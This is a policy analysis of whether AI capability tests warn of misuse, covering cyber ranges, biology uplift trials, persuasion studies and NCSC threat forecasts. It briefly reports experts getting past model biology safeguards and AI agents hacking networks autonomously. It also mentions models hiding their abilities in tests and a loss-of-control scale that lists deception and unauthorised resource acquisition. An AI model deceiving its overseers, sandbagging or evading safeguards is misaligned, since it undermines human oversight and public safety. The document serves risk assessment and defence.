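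The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, took a similar position on Zero Energy. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

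### An early objection to cyber tests

In February 2025, before most of these tests existed, Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that testing a model's ability measures only part of the risk. They wrote that testers should also consider whether attackers would adopt the model, how much damage they could do with it, and costs. When they applied this approach to models used as hacking assistants, they found that the models usually complied with requests but were only moderately accurate, and they rated the risk as moderate.

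That rating is out of date because it covered assistants that answer questions, and by the end of 2025 attackers were using agents that did much of the work themselves. Attackers' adoption of AI is also no longer in doubt. The criticism of the tests holds up better. AISI has presumably addressed part of it by publishing the cost of each run and building a range with some defences. But AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, and its scores still don't account for who would use the models or against whom.

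### Do attackers or defenders gain first?

Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws. AISI used a range of leading models to look for flaws in a copy of its research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems within two weeks. Palo Alto Networks, which took part in Project Glasswing, reported completing a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, though it sells security products.

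Defenders have some natural advantages in finding flaws. They can read their own source code, and many of them can search the same software at once and share the results. They can also find all the flaws in a piece of software, leaving none for attackers. Mythos found little in curl, which was disappointing as a demonstration of the model but encouraging for defenders, since an attacker using it would presumably have found little there either.

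Repairing flaws is slower. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, point out that much real harm comes from public flaws that some users have not yet fixed. Suppose a software maker finds 100 flaws and publishes repairs for 90 of them, and a customer installs 70% of the repairs. The customer has fixed 63 flaws and still has 37, and the published repairs help attackers find 27 of those. The customer is safer than before from an attacker who could have found all 100 flaws alone, but may be in more danger from one who could have found none.

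The evidence therefore suggests that large software makers with early access gained first from Mythos, since they could search for flaws for months before a comparable open-weight model existed. Organisations that only use the software gained later, if they installed the repairs, and those with outdated systems may not have gained at all. Mythos improved most clearly at exploiting flaws, which is worth more to attackers than to defenders, who mainly use it to check which flaws are real. We can't tell from this whether attackers or defenders are ahead overall, because prevented attacks leave no record and so can't be compared with the attacks that AI made possible.

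### Which scores rose before misuse did?

The table compares the measures with the attacks described earlier. Most of the attacks are dated by when a company published the case, which was after the attack began, so the real warning was shorter than it appears from these dates.

| Measure | When it moved | What attackers did | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Models first solved expert-level tasks from April 2025 | Major cases published in August and November 2025 | A few months' notice, then little more |
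| Time horizon | Rose steadily from late 2024; near its limit by spring 2026 | The same cases | Showed the direction but not the date |
| Exploiting real flaws | Jumped in April 2026 | Google reported the first criminal use of AI to develop an attack on an unknown flaw in May 2026 | Too close together to count |
| Finding flaws | No public test with room at the top by June 2026 | The same case | None |
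| Complete attacks on simulated networks | First success in April 2026 | People directing AI had broken into real organisations in 2025; Google had found a fully automated system by November 2026 | Too late for the first kind of attack, perhaps seven months early for the second |

Public capture-the-flag tests lost their usefulness fastest. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, had dismissed public cyber benchmarks as "useless" by late 2025. AISI's expert tasks stayed useful for longer, since Mythos Preview still failed more than a quarter of its attempts at them in April 2026.

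Simulated networks gave late warning of attacks in 2025 because AISI was waiting for a model to finish without help, while real attackers were willing to help their models. The average number of steps completed was more informative than the number of complete successes. Opus 4.6 could already do half of The Last Ones before any model finished it, and a person could have done some of the remaining steps. Zero Energy's headline result gave no such warning, since it went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to complete success with GPT-6 Astra.

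AISI published its Zero Energy result on 1 December, which was also too late to warn of the attacks of autumn 2026. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The increase is hard to interpret, because it could be a rise from a few cases to a dozen or from hundreds to thousands, and victims may also have become quicker to suspect AI. But at least one attack, which the prime minister called "AI-enabled", was serious enough to leave some Department for Work and Pensions services offline for at least a week, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

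Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability in 2027. Attackers could then use that ability without safeguards, as AISI did, which would allow a better check on Zero Energy. If break-ins at organisations with good security but no active monitoring become much more common soon afterwards, the test will have given several months' warning. If they do not, the conditions AISI left out probably matter more than the ability it measured.

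## What do tests show about mass-casualty weapons and influence operations?

A model can do very well in a test of biology or persuasion without bringing an attacker much closer to doing harm, because weapons also require materials and hands-on skill, and propaganda requires an audience. Researchers have studied this most closely in biology, where three studies of novices appear to disagree.

### Three studies of novices

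All three studies compared people who could use AI models with people who had only the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the first, in which non-experts wrote plans for a laboratory procedure that produces a virus. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI grades such plans out of ten, and a plan that scores below five is missing something essential. It has also checked selected AI-written plans in a laboratory.

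Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, 34% of the group with a model would have done so. If 50% did, it would be 82%. AISI's report gives the ratio but not the two success rates, so the difference between them can't be calculated.

The second study is by the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and others. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tests. (This Zhang is not the author of the taxonomy of threat actors.) Ten people from non-scientific fields alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or without. Participants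 had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

The study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is also a ratio of odds. Their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices without models, or roughly three and a half times as high. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that recent models alone scored 55% to 61% on the same test, so the novices were evidently not using the models' full abilities.

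The third study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), reports a laboratory trial in which the non-profit Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, while the other had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

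### Better plans, but no more finished work

The three studies' results differ, but the studies measured different steps, and an advantage in planning can shrink greatly before the work is finished. The age of the models does not explain the difference, because all three studies used models from 2025 or earlier.

People with only the internet can often find the same information given enough time. In one of the eight test sets, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone a published paper that explained the key method, and novices with models scored no better than those without (53% against 58%). This is weak evidence because they accidentally left out part of the instructions, but it is consistent with the laboratory trial, where the internet group had eight weeks to search.

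Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of the internet group finds a workable plan within eight weeks. If models multiply the odds of finding one by 4.7, 95% of the group with models will do so. If one in ten people with a workable plan can then carry it out, the final success rates are 8% for the internet group and 9.5% for the group with models. In groups the size of Active Site's, that is about six people compared with seven.

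The models also gave bad advice. In November 2026 SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of one of the three core tasks by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, based on the volunteers' notebooks and conversations with the models. The reanalysis concentrates on a choice of components and method that volunteers could make entirely on a computer, before any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right components, but many of them had asked for several components and then used the wrong ones.

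| Stage of the task | Volunteers with models |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 |

On the original count, only 12 of the 56 people who had chosen correctly finished, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. On the new count, it was 12 of 29, or 41%. An average volunteer might have done worse, since people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, much of the failure happened at a step where one would expect a model to help most. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

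A novice would struggle to notice such an error. In the Scale AI study, novices with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain of an answer.

Hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge, still mattered. Of the 29 people who had made the right choices, 17 failed, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy sample looks like. Researchers disagree about how much protection the need for this skill gives. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They rely on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than on a trial. The Active Site trial gives them some support, since 55% of the internet group learned to grow cells without a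 teacher, which the organisers had expected to be much harder. But very few people in either group managed the whole sequence.

### What a trial of 153 people can rule out

A null result means a study found no clear difference, not that none exists. The organisers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Only nine people in total did, so chance had a large influence on the comparison. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

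Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people succeeded, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need roughly 900 volunteers to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The null result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but provides little evidence for or against a moderate one.

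Participants' partial progress suggests that the models helped somewhat. The model group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

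This trial could not show whether a novice could make a weapon, whatever its result. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The volunteers also did the tasks separately instead of as one project. An attacker would still have to spread whatever they had made.

Forecasters seem to have taken these further obstacles into account. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they considered a hypothetical future repeat of the trial in which models multiplied novices' success by five. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A doubling would still be extremely serious, but it is much less than the fivefold increase one would expect if laboratory skill were the only obstacle.

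### Newer models and more skilled users

The trial is already old by AI standards. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, according to a post by one of the organisers (METR, 2026). In the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled the volunteers, and they coped better with badly written questions.

The figures in the table give a rough estimate of what this might change. If all 60 people who asked for materials had used the right components and method, and 41% of them had then finished, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would about double the success rate without any improvement in hands-on skill. The estimate is probably too high, for the reason given above, and it covers only one of the core tasks.

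No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to be public yet. The closest is a planning exercise described in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection gave a small group of novices five hours to plan a laboratory project with either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3. The exercise measures marginal risk because it compares Beam with an existing open-weight model rather than with the internet. But nobody carried out the plans, and Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

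AISI reports from its own laboratory studies that novices can succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It has not published the details. Active Site found no link between use and success. The link AISI reports could also arise because people whose experiments are going well have more to ask about.

Tests of models working alone give mixed results. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or beat experts at biology tasks that also require software. In one demonstration, a laboratory robot successfully carried out a procedure that a model had written. Robots could eventually replace some of the manual skill an attacker needs, though the attacker would have to get access to one. Choosing the next experiment is harder for models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory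 records and asked models what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. When given a one-sentence hint, models often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so an expert who can supply the hint may gain much more than a novice who cannot.

All three of the main studies tested novices, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that people with university-level training may benefit more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. As an example of expert use, CSIS cites research published in August 2026 in which scientists used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of them and found 16 that worked. The project needed specialists, specially trained models and a great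 deal of laboratory screening. The state-linked scientists in Anthropic's report, described earlier, are closer to these specialists than to Active Site's volunteers. METR says trials with expert teams are essential but will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

Safeguards should make hosted models less useful to attackers than these studies suggest, but it is hard to say by how much. Zhang and colleagues report that about 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, which is weaker evidence than a direct test. AISI did test safeguards directly, on two systems released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to get round the first system's biology safeguards and more than seven hours to get round the second's. Open-weight models offer no such protection, and they may not lag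 far behind closed models in biology. Zhang, who wrote the taxonomy, reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

There is much less public evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons than on biological ones. Company safety frameworks tend to group all four together, but nearly all the published trials are about biology.

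The evidence for chemistry is mainly test scores. AISI has more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions on which people with doctorates or equivalent experience score 48%. It says that models' performance in chemistry is quickly catching up with their lead in biology, where they beat such experts by about 60%. It also reports that every frontier model it tests is better than experts at troubleshooting experiments. These scores correspond to the planning step in the biology studies, and no public trial has followed novices from planning to finished laboratory work in chemistry. Aum Shinrikyo's $69 million programme suggests that production can be difficult even for a well-funded group, but we cannot infer from one case before modern AI how much a model would have helped.

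Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, have received even less attention. The main obstacle is presumably getting the material, and question-and-answer tests cannot measure whether someone could do that.

The best-known recent work on AI and nuclear weapons is an argument rather than an experiment. In a September 2025 paper summarised by CSIS, David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI helps states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear plants. It could help them with simulation, procurement and passing on specialised knowledge, but it cannot give an individual enriched uranium or a factory. They add that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, might make a secret weapons programme smaller and harder to detect.

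The argument is persuasive because a large project can't finish before its slowest step does. Suppose a state needs four years to produce its nuclear material and two years to finish a design, and can do both at once. If AI halves the design time, the weapon still takes four years. If the state already has the material, the same help saves a year. An individual has neither the material nor any way to produce it, so saving time on design makes no difference. The example also suggests the argument's main weakness, which is that nobody outside a secret programme knows which step is holding it up.

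AI could also improve monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring the use of machine learning on satellite images and inspection data. But CSIS warns that commercial AI may advance faster than international monitoring, which usually improves through slower institutional steps.

### Persuasion with and without an audience

A model can produce finished propaganda, which it can't do with weapons. The main obstacle for influence operations is getting people to pay attention, and most of the operations in Anthropic's report failed to do that.

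Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on how persuasive AI is. One of them, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are particularly good evidence because giving away money is harder to fake than a changed answer on a questionnaire.

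*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

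Both experiments found that an AI model can change minds in an open argument. The second also found that occasional, disguised arguments have very little effect. That effect presumably depends on how often the subject comes up, so it might be larger for a topic that people discuss with a chatbot every day.

The eight-week experiment is the closer match to a covert state operation, because a state running one wants to hide its role. But the researchers provided the chatbot and recruited the people who used it, whereas a state would need control over an assistant that the target population already uses. Some governments may have that control over companies at home, but few would have it over the assistants people use in a rival country.

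The June experiment is closer to what a canvasser or a fraudster does, because it involves a direct conversation that can end in a payment. The dating-app studio described earlier worked in much the same way. A state could copy the method with fake personas that argue openly while hiding who runs them. Neither headline result covers this combination of the more effective style of persuasion and a concealed identity.

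An influence operation's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. If a state controls an assistant with ten million users and shifts their opinion by one point, the effect is equivalent to changing the minds of 100,000 people. If another state uses fake personas to argue openly about politics with 25,000 people, roughly the number that the dating apps reached in two weeks, and shifts their opinion by 21 points, the effect is equivalent to changing the minds of about 5,000. The second operation would need nearly half a million such conversations to match the first. It would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because people looking for a date may leave when the conversation turns to economic policy.

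These calculations assume that opinion on one policy stays fixed unless a state shifts it. In a real campaign, the other side also has AI models, and people hear from friends, newspapers and politicians. The early advantage of using a persuasive model may therefore fade as more campaigns do so. However, AISI reports that more people are using AI to research political questions, so a state that controlled a popular assistant would reach a growing audience without having to seek it out.

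### Measuring the bottleneck

In each of these fields, the model's output is the easiest thing to test, but measuring later steps on the route to harm is more informative. The last column of the table below is a judgement based on the studies above.

| Field | What most limits the actor | Usual measurement | Measurement that would track the limit better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, novices | Materials and completed laboratory work | Answers and written plans | Steps completed in repeated trials with the same harmless tasks |
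| Biology, experts | Choosing and interpreting experiments | Novice trials, expert-level questions | Time a trained team saves on a safe research project |
| Chemical weapons | Materials and production | Answers and troubleshooting | Completed work on a harmless stand-in |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear material and facilities | Few public tests | Signs of procurement and construction |
| Influence | An audience that trusts the source | Change in opinion per conversation | Real people reached, and their opinions weeks later |

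Some of these measurements do not involve testing a model. Companies that screen DNA orders, for instance, can observe access to biological materials. Developers' own tests could still get closer to the bottleneck than they usually do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer than textbook questions to what the novices failed at, but they still test the model without the person who has to do the work.

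The Breakout Scale, which Anthropic used, measures an influence operation's reach but not whether it changed anyone's mind. An experiment like Hackenburg and colleagues' measures that change, assuming the message reaches an audience. To estimate an operation's effect, an analyst would need to multiply the number of people reached by the change in opinion, excluding the operation's own fake accounts from the count.

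Laboratory trials are slow, but not necessarily more expensive than benchmarks. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $400,000 and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Staffing was the harder problem, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about every six months, testing several models at once, and using the results to check what the faster tests mean. Because Active Site's trial established a baseline for novices, a later trial could show whether models have started to make a difference.

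METR accepts that this works only for a release that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can strengthen its safeguards and accept a higher risk for a few months while it does so. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this after publishing the weights, so it would need the laboratory result beforehand.

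## What would an early-warning system have to monitor?

An early-warning system would have to monitor more than models' scores on capability tests, because an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, can get the model and anything else they need, and can beat the defenders. Each of these conditions leaves different traces, and different people can see them.

Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, divides the contest with attackers into three spaces, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026). The far space is the attackers' home ground, the mid space is infrastructure they share with everyone else, such as cloud services, and the near space is the target's own systems. Horne was talking about where to fight attackers, but the division also helps show who can observe them. Intelligence services watch the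 far space, AI and cloud companies watch the mid space, and a victim usually sees only its own network.

### One indicator for each link

The table lists what an observer could measure at each link. The timings are rough judgements from the cases and tests in earlier sections.

| Link | What to measure | Who can see it | How early it moves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest and recruitment | Talk of using AI in attacks, job adverts, approaches to specialists | Intelligence services, police, researchers who follow criminal forums | Months or years before an attack | Most talk leads nowhere, and careful groups keep quiet |
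| Model ability | Scores on the step that most limits the attacker | Developers, government institutes, independent testers | Often months before misuse, sometimes too late | A model may have seen the answers, or may hide what it can do |
| Spread to open-weight models | The same tests, run on each new open-weight release | Anyone with suitable hardware | For hacking, about four to seven months after closed models | A state may already have something better |
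| Purchases | Orders for biological materials, equipment, chips or rented computing | Suppliers, banks, cloud companies, customs | Weeks to years before, if the attack needs them | Most buyers are legitimate, and many attacks need nothing unusual |
| Attempts on hosted models | Malicious requests, linked accounts, stolen keys | AI companies | Hours to months before the harm | Better detection raises the count, and private use is missing |
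| Incidents | Number, speed and starting point of attacks | Victims, insurers, incident-response firms, the NCSC | After the first victims but before later ones | Reporting habits change, and AI may leave no trace |
| Speed of defence | Time taken to install fixes and to notice intruders | Software makers, network owners, scanning services | Defenders can measure it at any time | Averages hide the slowest organisations |

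A row becomes a usable indicator once someone adds a number, a source and a date for checking it. For the fraud ring in earlier sections, the row on open-weight models might become "an open-weight model reaches the marked file in 40% of runs, for under $1,000". Testers could check this for every major release.

Recruitment is useful to monitor because it can show which skills criminal rings lack. Rings that cannot hack have to hire people who can, and some advertise for them. If those adverts halved in the months after a new open-weight model came out, while the number of ransom cases held steady, the rings might have found a substitute for hired hackers. An analyst who counted only conversations about AI would miss this. But the adverts would also fall if police closed a popular forum, so the analyst would need to check for that first.

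Monitoring purchases is useful only when the misuse requires something scarce. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, and a supplier may notice a strange order. But the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, an amount no bank or cloud company would notice. A state that trains its own frontier model has to buy so many chips that outsiders may see the build-up long before the model exists, though they can't tell from the chips how the state will use it.

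An early-warning system would also have to monitor how quickly defenders act, because their speed determines how much harm a given attacker can do. Suppose organisations take 30 days to install a security fix, and attackers need 20 days to work out an attack from it. Each organisation is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the exposure grows to 25 days, but a further cut to one day adds only four more. In May 2025 NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* said that the time between disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. Further increases in attackers' speed can therefore add little to the exposure. If attackers needed one day, organisations that installed fixes in ten days instead of 30 would cut their exposure from 29 days to nine.

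Britain already collects some of the data. The NCSC's Early Warning service tells organisations about suspicious activity or weaknesses on their networks. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that enrolment rose by 52% in a year and that the service matched and sent more than 50 million events. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and alerts after researchers found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. For early warning, the share of recipients who had fixed the flaw a week later would be more useful than the number of messages sent.

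### Triggers and warning levels

Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo for the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls on the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies to develop AI-specific indicators with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. These would be measurable signs that frontier models were approaching a level of national security concern, and each would have a defined response, such as stronger export controls or more spending on automated defence. The memo also recommends a dedicated team to track rivals' computing infrastructure, models, research, skilled workers and official AI doctrine.

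The most valuable part of this proposal is that it attaches responses to indicators, so a change in an indicator prompts action. But the memo doesn't specify any metric or the value that would set off a response, so most of the work remains to be done. Its two examples of responses are also slow to take effect. Export controls can limit the chips a rival gets next year, so they suit slow indicators such as a rival's construction of data centres, but they do nothing about an open-weight model that has already been released. That calls for a response that works within days, such as emergency patching. The proposal also focuses mainly on rival states, and tracking doctrine and data centres would not help detect a fraud ring, which has neither.

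The other proposal comes from Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology. They designed it to warn of an AI system escaping its operators' control, rather than misuse. They list seven worrying behaviours, including deception and acquiring resources without authorisation, and grade the evidence for them on five warning levels above a normal level of zero. The right-hand column below adapts these levels to a single misuse route.

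| Level | Loss of control, in brief | One misuse route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use | No model can do the step that limits the attacker |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Models can do the step in tests, but nobody is known to have tried it |
| 2 | Isolated real incidents, or several research findings on one indicator | A few real attempts, or several kinds of test that agree |
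| 3 | Multiple incidents with a consistent pattern | Repeated attempts by different actors |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Widespread attempts and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, with harm at scale and few ways to contain it | Harm at scale that defenders cannot contain |

Concealment does not belong in the misuse version, because nearly all criminals hide what they do. If concealment counted, even petty fraud would be evidence for level 4.

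By these definitions, AI-assisted data theft and extortion had reached level 4 by 2026. Biological weapons were at level 1 or 2, depending on how one interprets the case of the five scientists in Anthropic's report. A single national level would hide this difference, so each route needs its own level. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that there is hard evidence of malicious use but not yet of AI's potential to escape control, so such a scale may work better for misuse than for loss of control, its original purpose.

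The levels depend heavily on incidents, which is a problem for rare catastrophes. Extortion is common enough for an analyst to see level 3 before level 4. With a mass-casualty weapon, the first successful attack could raise the level from 1 to 5 in a day. Levels for these weapons would have to be based on evidence from earlier steps, such as suspicious orders or the number of novices who finish the laboratory work in a trial. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also leave concrete ways of reducing the risk to later publications.

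### The NCSC's fixed vocabulary

The NCSC has published the fullest government assessments of how AI changes the cyber threat, in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Each looks about two years ahead and uses the "probability yardstick" of Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
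| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probably | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

The gaps between the ranges keep the terms distinct. They also make analysts take a position, since no term covers 50%. Without a yardstick, one reader might take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%, and both could later claim the forecast was right.

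The latest assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028 and came out alongside the agency's annual review on 3 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports the review's main judgements. The NCSC is almost certain that AI will be a "force multiplier". It thinks it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends. It also judges that China is the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure and highly likely has the intent to do so.

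Two phrases in the ransomware forecast are vague enough to cause arguments later. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. "AI-powered malware" could mean any malware that an AI model helped to write, which is already common, or only malware that uses a model while it runs. ITPro mentions an existing example of the second kind, LameHug, which used a language model to generate its attack commands and which Ukrainian authorities linked to the Russian group APT28. Under the broad definition, the forecast amounts to little more than a prediction that ransomware will hit British infrastructure again.

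People who report these forecasts also tend to drop the fixed terms. In June 2026 the NCSC judged that attackers would use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology within critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine quoted this as "highly likely", but RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* said the attackers "will likely" do it. On the yardstick, that change lowers the probability from at least 80% to as low as 55%. techUK made the same substitution for the November ransomware forecast. It also wrote that states "will be able to" use AI in cyber operations, which is a much weaker claim than saying they will do so routinely.

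### How the earlier forecasts turned out

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the NCSC's January 2024 assessment, covered a period that is now over. The May 2025 assessment covers the period to 2027, so its results are provisional.

| Forecast | Term used | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | More serious incidents by 2025, but no clear rise in the share of businesses attacked | Unclear |
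| 2024: AI will add to the global ransomware threat | Likely | Criminals used AI for extortion, but fewer UK businesses reported ransomware | Too vague to settle |
| 2024: More advanced uses will arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | The major public cases date from August 2025 onwards | Right |
| 2024: AI will give little or no help with moving through a network | None | By Anthropic's estimate, AI did most of the tactical work in GTG-1002's 2025 break-ins | Probably wrong |
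| 2025: AI will improve existing methods, not create new kinds of threat | Highly likely | The NCSC has seen no new class of attack | Right so far |
| 2025: Skilled attackers will use AI automation for scale and evasion by 2027 | Highly likely | Several groups did so in 2026 | Right |
| 2025: Fully automated, advanced attacks will be developed by 2027 | Unlikely | Google found a system that discovered and exploited flaws without human involvement by November 2026 | Arguably overtaken |

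The NCSC was largely right about the kind of change AI would bring. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that none of the AI use it observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. The clearest example of greater scale is Vapor Panda, a China-linked group. According to ITPro, CrowdStrike says the group used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days.

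It was less good at predicting how fast attackers would automate. The last row isn't a clear miss, because something "unlikely" should happen about three times in ten, and it's debatable whether Google's discovery was an advanced attack from start to finish. But the next sentence of the 2025 assessment was too confident. It says that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop", with no probability attached. The 2024 assessment was more careful. Its main assumption was that no significant breakthrough in transformative AI would occur, and it told readers to keep that assumption under review. An early-warning system could monitor any such assumption.

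The ransomware forecast is hard to check because it claims only that AI will "contribute" to the threat. In the government's 2025/26 survey, reported in ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, 1% of British businesses had suffered ransomware, down from 3% in each of the two previous years. About 43% had suffered a breach or attack of any kind, much the same as the year before. AI may still have helped ransomware gangs, but better backups or police action may have hurt them more. The survey also covers only Britain, while the forecast was global.

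The 2024 assessment also said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would indicate that attackers had managed to harness AI. This indicator seemed to work at first, but the number of nationally significant incidents later fell. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) reports that the NCSC had classified a record 204 incidents in a year as nationally significant, nearly half of those it handled. In April 2026 Horne said the number was "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. The total for the year to August 2026 was 80, out of 337 incidents that needed the agency's support.

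The count of nationally significant incidents fell by 61% in a year when attackers plainly used AI more. Better defences, luck or a change in how the NCSC classifies incidents could each explain the drop. Anyone relying on this count alone would have concluded in August that the danger was receding. On 3 November Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, as The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports, and reports of AI-assisted attacks surged that month, as described earlier.

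### What is one alarm worth?

Even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose analysts are watching 1,000 groups, of which 20 are preparing an attack, and an indicator flags 80% of those 20 and 10% of the other 980. It will flag 16 dangerous groups and 98 harmless ones, so only 16 of its 114 alarms, or about 14%, will be real.

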